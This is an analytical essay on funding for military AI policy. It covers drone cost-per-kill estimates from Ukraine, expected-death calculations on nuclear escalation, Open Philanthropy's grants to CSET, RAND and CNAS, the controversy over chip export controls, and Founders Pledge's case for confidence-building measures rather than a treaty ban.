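In 2026 Matt Lerner, who leads research at the donors' charity Founders Pledge, compared Aguirre's estimate with the war in Ukraine. He wrote in *What happens when war gets automated?* that Ukraine's drones were "almost there", because they can evidently kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000.

The most likely source of that figure is Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces. He told The Economist that each kill cost $878 in matériel, according to *Wiping out one Russian soldier costs US$878, Ukrainian drone commander says* (Mazurenko, 2026). In June he told Reuters that the average over the past year was about $918, according to *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026).

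These may not be costs per death. On the day of the Reuters interview, Brovdi claimed that his forces had killed or wounded 102,000 Russians in twelve months, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone commander says his branch killed or wounded 102,000 Russians* (2026). Another of his counts, in Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them*, covers soldiers "killed or incapacitated". If the $918 applies to all 102,000 and half of them survived, each death cost about $1,840.

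The total is also odd. Multiplying $918 by 102,000 gives about $94 million, but Brovdi claimed 1.7 million sorties in the same period, which leaves $55 for each flight. Even a simple attack drone costs several hundred dollars. Either most of the drones returned, which is possible because many fly reconnaissance, or the $918 covers only part of what his forces spent. In either case, it presumably leaves out the pilots' pay and training, since he described the earlier figure as the cost of matériel. He also has an interest in making his forces look efficient.

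In 2024 another Ukrainian commander said that $100 million would pay for 5,000 lethal strikes, or $20,000 each. The newsletter article *Scaling to autonomous war drones* gives about $1,650 for the same year and says the cost would fall to between $270 and $400 by 2030 if the trend since then continued. Its author calls this an aggressive scenario, because the other side will respond with jamming, netting and better camouflage. The two estimates for 2024 differ by a factor of twelve, so they provide little basis for projecting a trend.

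Lerner's comparison does support Aguirre on the cost of killing people with drones. In 2020 a critic could reasonably have dismissed the idea that drones could kill people for a few hundred dollars each, but $1,000 or $2,000 is fairly close. Soldiers with trenches and jammers are also harder to kill than people on a street, so attacks on civilians could cost less per death.

But by Aguirre's definition, the number of people an attacker needs matters more than the price, and it took an entire branch of the armed forces a year to achieve Brovdi's results. Human pilots still control most of Ukraine's drones. Lerner mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto soldiers' faces and then fires. That would be much closer to what Aguirre had in mind, but one such drone wouldn't show that a handful of people can launch 100,000.

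### Soldiers' lives against the risk of nuclear war

Aguirre thought the most worrying way the weapons could destabilize the world was probably by raising the risk of a wider war. He weighed this risk against the best argument for the weapons, that they would save soldiers' lives.

Suppose that *N* soldiers will die in a war that people fight, and that *M* people will die if it leads to a nuclear exchange. The probability of that exchange is *Pn* with human forces and *Py* with autonomous ones. Expected deaths are then *N* + *Pn* × *M* with soldiers and *Py* × *M* with machines. Replacing the soldiers changes the total by

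$$P_y M - (N + P_n M) = (P_y - P_n)M - N$$

Aguirre's post mistakenly prints a different result, (*Py* − *Pn*)(*M* − *N*). If the machines don't change the risk at all, that expression equals zero, even though *N* soldiers have survived. It therefore makes the machines look bad after any increase in risk, whereas in the correct version the increase has to be larger than *N*/*M*.

The mistake makes little practical difference because *N*/*M* is tiny. If *N* is 50,000 soldiers and *M* is 4 billion deaths in a nuclear war, raising the probability of that war by just over a thousandth of a percentage point would cancel the benefit.

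The commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* did a similar calculation for the whole world. Wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year. If automation cut that by a quarter, it would save roughly 650,000 lives in thirty years. For nuclear war he took 4 billion deaths and a probability of 10%, within the ranges that Aguirre had given for the next few decades. That makes 400 million expected deaths, so the relative increase in nuclear risk that cancels the gain is

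$$\frac{650{,}000}{0.10 \times 4{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.16\%$$

In other words, the weapons would do net harm if they raised the probability of nuclear war from 10% to more than 10.016%. Aguirre had used the example of a 10% relative increase, from 10% to 11%, which would cause 40 million deaths in expectation. The commenter thought that increase too pessimistic but admitted that it would cause far more deaths than the weapons would prevent.

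The threshold depends on the starting assumptions. The first and last rows below use the ends of Aguirre's ranges.

| Deaths in a nuclear war | Probability | Expected deaths | Relative increase that cancels 650,000 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 5 million | 13% |
| 4 billion | 10% | 400 million | 0.16% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 1.4 billion | 0.05% |

On the most optimistic assumptions, even Aguirre's 10% increase would cause fewer deaths than automation prevents. But someone who holds the middle view should care almost only about the effect on nuclear risk. The commenter more or less accepted this, and wrote that it now seemed apparent that nuclear escalation mattered much more than some of the direct effects he had been counting.

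The calculation doesn't show that autonomous weapons raise the risk. If they lowered it by 0.16%, they would save another 650,000 lives. Aguirre's best argument that they raise it is about machines fighting other machines. An army wants its weapons to behave predictably, but an enemy can exploit a predictable weapon, so designers will be under pressure to make weapons unpredictable as well as fast. Two forces armed with such weapons could set off the kind of "flash war" that Scharre fears.

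The commenter replied that a clash is less likely to escalate if nobody has died in it. He also asked how the weapons could be so dangerous and yet seem so safe to the governments using them. Both can be true, because a president might order an attack that looks safe and turn out to be wrong. His first point is stronger. In 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that it would have killed about 150 people in return for an unmanned aircraft. But that incident involved a single drone, and the two sides had hours to think, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if hundreds of machines were exchanging fire within seconds.

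The calculation also doesn't show that campaigning reduces the risk. Aguirre insisted that nobody serious wanted one side to disarm alone. The commenter answered that stigmatizing the weapons mainly in English-speaking countries amounts to disarming one side, and that a government must be willing to build a weapon to bargain with a rival over giving it up. Aguirre found this strange, since a country that wants an agreement must at least be prepared to go without the weapon. A government can be willing to do either if it says it will stop if its rivals do. A public campaign would find it much harder to send such a conditional message, because people who have come to see a weapon as monstrous won't want their own army to have it on any terms.

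The ban Aguirre wanted first also wouldn't cover the weapons most likely to start a nuclear war by accident. He wanted states to begin by banning weapons like the drones in *Slaughterbots*, which he thought had little military value for major powers. For weapons that fight other weapons, he suggested negotiated rules on matters such as human control, tracking and the spread of the technology. A treaty on autonomous weapons would also leave out most uses of AI in nuclear command systems. A donor persuaded by the calculations of nuclear risk therefore has a reason to fund work on escalation, but only a weak reason to fund a campaign against small drones.

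## Open Philanthropy's grants to security policy centers

While effective altruists argued about treaties on their forum, Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, was paying for policy advice to the US government. In January 2019 it recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. CSET studies how new technologies, above all AI, affect national and international security. (Open Philanthropy "recommends" grants because the money usually comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.)

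### The founding of CSET

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* begins its case for the grant by endorsing an argument by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, that American security policymakers often care too much about technological superiority. Having better technology than a rival doesn't prevent accidents or what Danzig calls emergent effects, which come from a whole system rather than from any one part. His example is the First World War, which he traces to the way countries had adapted to new technology.

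Open Philanthropy counted arms races among these effects, along with "use it or lose it" strikes, in which a country attacks first because it expects to lose its weapons if it waits. It feared that a single-minded pursuit of superiority would make such dangers much worse. Anthony Aguirre had much the same worry a year later, but he wanted a treaty. Open Philanthropy wanted better-informed officials, because it expected governments to face more and more decisions about AI spending and regulation. It thought nobody could yet foresee the details of those decisions, but that good advisers would be useful in any case.

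The plan depended heavily on the first director, Jason Matheny. He had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and sat on the national commission on AI that Congress created in 2018. He had also worked in global health for years and co-founded New Harvest, a charity that promotes meat grown from cells. Open Philanthropy thought security officials would listen to him and that he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible with limited money. It had asked defence and intelligence leaders about his reputation, but they spoke on background, so outsiders can't check what they said.

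Matheny's founding team included William Hannas, who had analysed Chinese technology for the CIA, and Michael Sulmeyer, who had worked on arms control and strategic stability at the Pentagon. Helen Toner came from Open Philanthropy after studying Chinese AI in Beijing. With this team, CSET could have specialized in preventing escalation as easily as in competition with China.

Open Philanthropy also published its doubts that CSET would have anything useful to tell officials while advanced AI was still so speculative, and its concern that CSET might draw their attention to AI too early and lead to harmful regulation. It said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. But it was willing to let many grants fail if a few succeeded on a very large scale, and by that standard it called this one "an excellent bet".

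Matheny left CSET after about two years. By March 2021 he was working in the Biden White House, and Dewey Murdick, who had led CSET's data science, became director. Five months later, Open Philanthropy recommended nearly $39 million more for CSET, so it evidently thought the center could manage without its founder.

### The grants of 2021

Good Ventures lists two general support grants to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2021, both meant particularly for its work on security and AI. Open Philanthropy recommended the first, for $8 million, in January. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists the second, for $38.92 million over three years.

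CSET announced a larger increase in its grant, $42 million, which it said brought its total funding to more than $100 million from 2019 to 2025. The difference is probably a separate biosecurity grant, judging by the dates and amounts. Open Philanthropy recommended $3.33 million over three years for CSET to study biological research that could be misused, and Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists a biosecurity grant to CSET in August 2021, the same month as the main grant. The two grants total $42.25 million.

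The three grants for AI total $101.92 million, or $105.25 million with the biology grant. Both totals fit CSET's figure of "more than $100 million". The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives a lower figure of $97 million for 2019 to 2021, which equals $55 million plus $42 million and leaves out the $8 million from January.

### Preparing advice before governments need it

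*Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which Open Philanthropy published while Joe Biden was president-elect, explains why the organization funded work of this kind. It opens with the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over a million people working at nuclear sites. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the danger. Ash Carter and others wrote a report for it, and in late 1991 Carnegie's president arranged for them to present their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar.

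Carter stayed after the meeting to draft a bill with the senators' staff. Nunn recalled that they built a consensus among senators within three or four weeks. The Nunn-Lugar programme then paid former Soviet states to secure or destroy their weapons, and by 2013 it had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. The attraction for a philanthropist is that a foundation pays for a study and a government then spends hundreds of millions of dollars on what the study recommends.

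The details make the example a little less impressive. By Carter's account, which the post quotes in a footnote, the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he briefed them. His report probably improved the law and sped up its passage, but they might well have passed one without it. The aim of keeping Soviet warheads from terrorists was also uncontroversial in Washington.

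With AI, Open Philanthropy wasn't sure which policies to support. It said, for example, that tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or might increase them by shifting development to countries with lower safety standards. It called this "sign uncertainty", meaning that even a successful project could prove harmful.

The post shows with invented numbers how much this matters. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If there is also a 20% chance that the grant does 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to

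$$0.4 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 100 = 20$$

units, at $50,000 each. The grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, but it has become half as cost-effective. A funder that reasons this way will prefer research and training to campaigns for particular laws, because well-trained people can change their advice when they learn more. A treaty campaign can't easily reverse its demand.

The post doesn't apply the test to autonomous weapons. It notes only that the Nunn-Lugar example isn't an argument for making "aggressive AI arms control measures" an urgent priority. But a donor who agreed with Kyle Bogosian that campaigners mostly restrain democracies would see a serious chance that the campaigners' work does harm, and would rate it lower.

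Open Philanthropy's definition of its subject also left little room for military AI. It wanted to improve the outcome of *transformative AI*, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Narrow military systems could in theory qualify, if the United States and Russia automated parts of their nuclear command and this accidentally caused a large nuclear war. In a footnote, the funder adds that it might not focus on such cases, because donations might achieve little there and even a very large nuclear war might not matter much to the long-run future. People who care mainly about the next few decades would find the second reason hard to accept, but it helps explain why a funder that feared escalation spent so little on preventing it directly.

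### What CSET produced

By the time of the August 2021 grant, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. Their subjects included military AI, robotics patents and small data, according to The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper. Murdick told the paper that long-term funding left his researchers free to find the problems most relevant to officials. The funding also helped CSET prepare people for government jobs, which it considered part of its purpose. Former staff were by then working for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress.

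CSET's recent work is easier to sort by subject. The examples below come from its 2025 annual report, which presents its output to donors (CSET, 2026), so they are work it chose to highlight, not a random sample.

| Subject | Examples from 2025 |
|---|---|
| Military AI | A study of nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by China's military; advice to the Pentagon on adopting AI |
| Chips and China | A tool that tracks China's progress in making semiconductors; reports on China's pursuit of artificial general intelligence; Senate testimony on Chinese technology transfer |
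| Workforce | A tool showing where the US trains and needs AI and cyber specialists; comments on high-skilled immigration; a workshop on workers for chip factories |
| Frontier safety | A closed workshop on AI systems that automate AI research; a framework for comparing companies', charities' and governments' proposals on frontier AI |
| Other | Biosecurity, open science, space |

Some of the work is hard to classify. The study of Chinese contracts concerns military AI, but CSET says it also informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China, so it could go in either row. Much of the work on military AI is about what China's army is buying or what prevents the American army from using AI more. The annual report doesn't mention any work on restricting autonomous weapons.

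Frontier safety is a minority of this output. Open Philanthropy filed all its general grants to CSET under risks from advanced AI, so a count by label would assign more than $100 million to that cause, though much of the research was about Chinese industry and American workers. This may still be reasonable, since Open Philanthropy wrote in its post that it would pay for immediate and tractable work if the work had a decent chance of improving how transformative AI turns out, whatever the recipient's own motives.

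### RAND, CNAS and other recipients

Matheny became president of RAND, a much older and larger research institute, and Open Philanthropy then funded his work there. In April 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at his discretion, which he used to start a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. It gave another $10.5 million in October 2023, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Other grants included $2.5 million more for the training and research in 2024, and $5 million for several initiatives. RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center then received $6 million.

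These five gifts add up to $29.5 million. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026), a page on a site that compiles grant data, lists another $10 million in September 2025. Open Philanthropy was backing Matheny's judgement as much as any particular project, and said it had been impressed by his work at IARPA, CSET and the White House.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where Paul Scharre works, started with much smaller grants. In 2018 it received $400,352 for Danzig to spread his argument about superiority (Open Philanthropy, *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*). In October 2020 it received $116,744 for work on AI and security (Open Philanthropy, *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects*). It then received $5.1 million over three years from July 2022 (Good Ventures, *Center for a New American Security —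 Work on AI Governance*). Good Ventures lists a further $8.3 million over three years for AI policy and governance, awarded in June 2025.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank separate from the foundation in the Nunn-Lugar story, received $597,717 for research on international AI governance led by Matt Sheehan. It received a second grant of $443,732 in April 2025 for work on international governance and frontier AI companies, according to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)*.

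Open Philanthropy also made a smaller grant of $240,597 to the Institute for Security and Technology for an initiative on controlling exports of AI chips. It gave a centre at Stanford $365,361 to study hypothetical crises involving AI and strategic stability, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI and Strategic Stability*, though the site marks that entry as having failed its source check. The Stanford project is directly about escalation, and its grant was less than half a percent of what CSET received.

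### Grants for limits on weapons

None of this money openly funded a campaign against autonomous weapons. The closest was a $101,187 grant to CNAS in September 2021, described in Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI*. It paid for a working group of experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to look for confidence-building measures on military AI. Such a group could help avert a "flash war" without any country giving up weapons, so the grant was an inexpensive test of the ideas that had led Open Philanthropy to found CSET.

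The Future of Life Institute campaigned against autonomous weapons. Open Philanthropy gave the institute general support every year from 2016 to 2020, in addition to helping fund the 2015 safety grants. Open Philanthropy lists grants of $100,000 in 2016, $100,000 in 2017, $250,000 in 2018, $100,000 in 2019 and $176,000 in 2020, for a total of $726,000. It spread the 2018 grant over two years, so that grant provided less than $250,000 a year.

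| Recipient | Grants counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2019–2021 | $105.3 million |
| RAND | From April 2023, without the $10 million on Longterm Wiki | $29.5 million |
| CNAS | 2018–2025 | $14.1 million |
| Carnegie Endowment | Two grants, the later in 2025 | $1.0 million |
| Future of Life Institute | General support, 2016–2020 | $0.7 million |

The totals for RAND and CNAS are minimums because both received other small grants before 2021. CSET alone received about 145 times as much as the institute received in general support. The working group on confidence-building measures accounts for less than 0.1% of the money in the table.

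The Future of Life Institute's "general support" grants were also for more specific work than the label suggests. The 2017 grant was mainly for running a competition for technical research on AI risk, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — General Support*. Good Ventures describes the 2020 grant as funding for educational material on the same subject. When the institute told Open Philanthropy its main plans in 2016, it listed a news service on catastrophic risks, an AI safety conference, travel to AI conferences and a campaign against nuclear weapons, but nothing on autonomous weapons.

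Some of the money may still have helped the weapons campaign, because a grant for one activity frees other funds, but the amount must have been small. In 2018 the institute spent about $3 million, of which at most $360,000 went to outreach, including the campaign. Open Philanthropy's two-year grant averaged $125,000 a year, or about 4% of the institute's 2018 spending. If that money was spread across the institute's activities in proportion to their spending, at most about $15,000 of it went to outreach that year.

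Open Philanthropy's view of the nuclear campaign suggests what it might have thought of the other campaign. The institute wanted to spend about $100,000 persuading universities, cities and others not to invest in companies that make new nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy agreed that nuclear advocacy was neglected and needed new voices, but doubted that stigma would change policy. It also thought winning a divestment campaign would do little to change wider attitudes to nuclear weapons.

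A similar but weaker doubt applies to Stop Killer Robots, because it also relies on stigma. Its members lobby governments for a specific treaty, a method that worked for landmines and cluster munitions. Open Philanthropy could have tested this approach with a grant as small as the one to CNAS. If it considered doing so, it didn't explain its decision in any of these grants.

### Chip controls and the charge of influence

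CSET's critics have objected mostly to its part in American policy on China. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argued that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET, because White House officials who had worked there had long wanted to restrict exports to slow Chinese AI. *DeepSeek vs Deep State*, a newsletter post by jacobkdavis, blames the same network and refers to the author's own articles from 2023 and 2024. Jacobin ran pieces on the subject in both those years, so the two criticisms may come from the same writer.

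The evidence about the people involved is better. Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that after Matheny joined the White House, he brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets the government borrow university staff. Semafor, a news site, called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the effort to restrict chip exports. Georgetown kept paying his salary while he was at the White House, but the government reimbursed the university each month, so Open Philanthropy wasn't paying for his work for Biden.

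The Examiner mainly alleges a conflict of interest. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz complained to federal agencies that AI fellows on loan might be shaping policy for their organizations' funders. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

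Open Philanthropy launched CSET two years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, and CSET says it published its main paper on AI chips a year before the pandemic shortages made headlines. These dates don't fit the idea that he funded CSET to help the company. The more general complaint about donor influence is harder to dismiss because, as the Examiner points out, donors often support people who already agree with them. A funder that chooses such experts can get its preferences to the White House without giving anyone instructions.

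Open Philanthropy hasn't claimed to be neutral about the result. Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog on the EA Forum), who led its AI governance grantmaking and handled the founding grant to CSET, listed the export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment as arguably concrete progress on the worst risks from AI. He credited such progress to dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. He was defending quiet policy work against the view that public warnings matter most, but a critic of CSET could quote the passage as an admission that Open Philanthropy favored the controls.

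The controls are an example of sign uncertainty because they could either reduce risk or increase it. They may keep the most powerful AI in fewer hands and leave more time to make it safe, but they may also convince Chinese leaders that China is in a race and must build its own chips. If the harm is as likely and as large as the benefit, the controls' expected value is zero, however skilfully CSET's alumni wrote the rules. The controls also give the United States a technological lead, which Danzig had warned officials not to confuse with security.

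CSET's defenders say it calmed officials in Washington more than it alarmed them, because its early research found Chinese AI less advanced than many officials believed. Toner has argued that restricting chipmaking equipment was the sound part of the policy, but that the government did this badly and then shifted its attention to the chips. CSET's *Funding Policy* says the centre doesn't advocate for policies, although its authors may judge which actions would promote security.

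The centre often describes its subject as a contest. Its first spring symposium, in April 2025, was titled "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". The main speaker was Alan Estevez, who had run the part of the Commerce Department that issued the chip controls, and he joined CSET's advisory board later that year. This framing is quite different from the warning about superiority that justified the founding grant, but it doesn't prove that CSET wanted a race, since officials are more likely to listen to people who use the same terms they do.

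The critics also overstate CSET's influence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of an AI race with China to technology companies, which have used it to argue for policies from military partnerships to lighter regulation. Officials who wanted to keep advanced chips from the Chinese army also had their own reasons. CSET probably influenced the form of the chip controls more than the decision to confront China.

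A similar argument surrounds the Horizon Institute, which Good Ventures also funds and which places technology fellows in government. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as others in the Defense and Commerce departments and the White House. Horizon answered that the programme doesn't pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology. The nearly even split between the parties supports this answer, but it would do little to reassure someone worried about a donor gaining influence over both parties.

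### Priorities and donors since 2025

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. That year Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer stands to gain personally, but the critics' objection still partly holds, because the charity has more to give away if Anthropic does well.

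The funder's recent AI grants lean towards testing and securing frontier models. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists twenty grants from June 2025, including thirteen for risks from advanced AI, worth about $29 million. The largest of these, $10.9 million to the OpenMined Foundation, is for secure computing environments where outsiders can evaluate language models. The $8.3 million for CNAS is the second largest, so security think tanks remain a priority. None of the thirteen has autonomous weapons as its stated subject.

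The main donors limit what they will fund. In late 2024 Muehlhauser wrote that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy, though his team recommended such work to other donors. A critic in the same discussion estimated that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, which would leave few other donors. Muehlhauser disputed the figure, especially for his own team, and said the real shortage was of promising projects.

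CSET has had to find other supporters. It expected Open Philanthropy's money to last through 2025, and its list of donors for that year doesn't include Open Philanthropy. In September 2026, however, Open Philanthropy was still the only donor above $10 million on CSET's list of all donors to date. Two donors gave $1 million or more in 2025: Craig Falls, a private individual, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the Hewlett Foundation each gave between $100,000 and $999,999. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists a modest twelve-month grant of $275,000 from October 2024.

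Adding up the lowest amount in each band gives about $2.4 million for 2025, while Open Philanthropy's grants averaged roughly $15 million a year from 2019 to 2025. The true total could be far higher because the top band has no upper limit, but a donor of that size will be difficult to replace.

Helen Toner became CSET's interim executive director in September 2025 and led a review of its direction. For 2026, CSET plans to do more analysis of the American and Chinese technology industries, study how the United States can responsibly use AI for national security, and expand its work on the security and governance of frontier AI. It also gives its own research grants. The current call concerns the risks of frontier models that companies use internally before releasing them, according to Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*,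 Toner said that think tanks now face more competition in this field and that CSET's expertise on China sets it apart.

The new donors bring more ordinary conflicts of interest. They include Nvidia, which sells the chips that the export controls restrict; Leidos, a military contractor; and Forterra, which makes self-driving vehicles for armies. These three companies' gifts in 2025 were all under $100,000, and Nvidia's was under $15,000, too little to buy much influence over an organization of CSET's size. Google.org's gift is a bigger concern because Google develops frontier models and sells AI to the Pentagon, and CSET gives advice on both.

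## Founders Pledge's case for funding strategic risks instead of a ban

In *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, Christian Ruhl (2022) of Founders Pledge, a charity that advises technology entrepreneurs on their giving, recommended confidence-building measures as one of the best ways to reduce the risks of military AI. Open Philanthropy had tried them out with one small grant eight months earlier, in September 2021. Ruhl wrote for donors who care about humanity's long-run survival, many of whom were sceptical about work on autonomous weapons. Anthony Aguirre disagreed with the sceptics and wanted a treaty. Ruhl thought donors should fund work on the subject but leave the campaign for a ban to others.

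### Why Ruhl doesn't recommend a ban

In the online summary of its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, Founders Pledge explains why the subject can be neglected despite so much publicity. The largest organizations concentrate on humanitarian harm. Few people study the strategic risks, meaning the ways military AI could make great-power war, nuclear war or a disaster with artificial general intelligence more likely, and those few receive even less money. A treaty ban is the best-known remedy but not the most tractable.

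The UN talks in Geneva have so far given Ruhl little reason to change his mind about treaties. In September 2026, states agreed only on a non-binding text, according to OECD's *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Ruhl also told a reader that arguments about what counts as autonomy had slowed the talks for years. He preferred to ask how more autonomy in more systems could destabilize relations between states, so his subject includes early-warning and decision-support software.

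The summary gives no dollar figures for the claim that strategic work gets less money. The closest estimate is in Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, which puts philanthropic funding for unofficial diplomacy involving the United States at $1 million to $4 million a year. Another $100,000 would increase that funding by 2.5% to 10%. But the estimate includes talks on subjects other than military AI, and it excludes research. CSET alone received about $15 million a year from Open Philanthropy, and some of that paid for studies of military AI. Strategic work therefore looks much less neglected when think tanks are counted along with diplomacy.

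### How fast machines could turn a collision into a war

Ruhl calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" because he worries mostly about the other disasters they could set off. He worries about this partly because of their speed. In 2023 Founders Pledge helped pay for a workshop that included a crisis exercise set in 2030. Its *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes the scenario, in which China is holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, the United States has sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines, and both sides have large numbers of autonomous systems in the area.

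A war could start from there without anyone choosing it. Suppose each side jams the other's radio links. The pilots lose contact with their drones, which then depend on their own software. This is why a draft paper for the workshop expected both sides to need some autonomy. A Chinese drone then collides with an American one. The American drones have orders to "shoot second", that is, only if attacked, but their software classifies the collision as an attack and they open fire. The Chinese drones have the same orders and fire back. By the time the admirals know what is happening, both sides have lost ships and each believes the other started it.

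To protect its remaining ships, each side now wants to destroy the other's radars and command posts. Some of these may also serve nuclear forces. If China's leaders lose contact with part of their nuclear arsenal, they have to consider whether the Americans are about to destroy the rest, and whether to use it first.

Only the early part of this sequence happens at machine speed. Leaders would probably still have hours or days to stop before deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. Fast weapons therefore raise the risk of an accidental battle much more clearly than the risk of nuclear war, though accidental battles between nuclear powers are dangerous in themselves.

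### How people come to trust a false alarm

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. Simmons-Edler and colleagues likewise count the erosion of human oversight among the new risks of AI-powered weapons. The consequences could be worst in nuclear command. In *AI in military decision-making*, Garcia (2025) considers the use of AI in nuclear command the most serious long-term risk.

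In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and partly because the system was new and he didn't entirely trust it.

An officer with a better system might be less sceptical. To use invented numbers, suppose an AI early-warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. During a crisis, the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in 100,000. When the alarm sounds, the probability that the attack is real is

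$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.00001}{0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.001 \times 0.99999} \approx 1\%$$

The alarm is almost certainly false, but an officer who has heard that the system is right 99.9% of the time could easily think the attack is almost certainly real. If he reports it as real, the president has a few minutes to decide whether to launch before the missiles would land. Humans make every decision in this sequence, so requiring human control of nuclear weapons wouldn't prevent a mistaken launch.

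Better software should also produce fewer false alarms, which is the main argument for using it. If false alarms become ten times rarer and officers become twice as likely to believe each one, the risk from false alarms falls to a fifth of what it was, but if officers become twenty times as likely to believe each one, the risk doubles. Nobody has enough data from real nuclear alerts to say which is more realistic. Early warning is only part of the problem, since Maas and colleagues outlined six ways AI in or around nuclear forces could make escalation more likely.

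### Two rules for donors

Ruhl advises donors to put strategic risks first, including the effects on nuclear stability. He also advises them to focus on the states most likely to develop and use autonomous systems, perhaps starting with bilateral talks, instead of trying to include every state.

If the worst outcome is a war between the United States and China, the second rule makes sense, because a hundred other countries' signatures would do little to prevent it. Campaigners take the opposite approach at the General Assembly, where Togo's vote counts as much as China's. But the rule is harder to apply than it sounds. Turkey makes the Kargu-2, and Ukraine, Russia and Israel are all developing or using weapons with some autonomy, so a donor who wanted to cover the likeliest users would need to talk to many more than two governments.

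One reader suggested pressuring the companies that build the weapons, as campaigners had done with makers of cluster munitions. Ruhl conceded that he should have looked more closely at the private sector but still thought states were the better target because they create the demand.

He recommends research on strategic risks and confidence-building measures. The charity also funds Track II dialogues, where retired officials and scholars from rival countries can discuss ideas that a serving diplomat couldn't raise without seeming to make an offer. Matt Lerner, who leads the charity's research, wrote that this money pays for refreshments and conference rooms.

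### Rules for encounters at sea

In 2023 Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, set up to build on the charity's research into great-power conflict and military technology, gave CNAS $100,000 to study an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement". On Founders Pledge's advice, a fund run by the German charity Effektiv Spenden added $100,000 for a workshop.

The obvious precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 25 May 1972 after a series of collisions and near misses. The two navies promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships and agreed to meet every year to discuss complaints, without giving up any ships or guns. The agreement reduced misunderstandings, and dangerous encounters became less common, but it couldn't prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988, two Soviet vessels intentionally bumped two American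 warships in the Black Sea because the Soviet government denied that the American ships had a right to sail there.

The rules the United States agreed with China have a poorer record. The two countries signed memoranda on encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015. China cancelled the talks that reviewed naval encounters in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In 2023 the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the decade before. Measures like these depend on both governments wanting them, and they may fail in the crises they were designed for.

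The CNAS project found a more basic gap in the 2014 memorandum, which relies on older agreements to define a military vessel. Their combined definitions seem to exclude uncrewed vessels. Experts at the workshop considered remedies including signals that show how autonomous a vessel is, areas where neither side uses autonomous systems, and a dedicated hotline.

CNAS chose to cover all uncrewed systems, whether remotely piloted or autonomous, because the two differ in software, which a rival can't check from a distance. This problem also weakens Stuart Russell's proposal for a treaty. A limit on how close any drone may come to a ship avoids the problem because the other navy can see whether the drone complies, but nobody can verify a promise not to fire first until the shooting starts.

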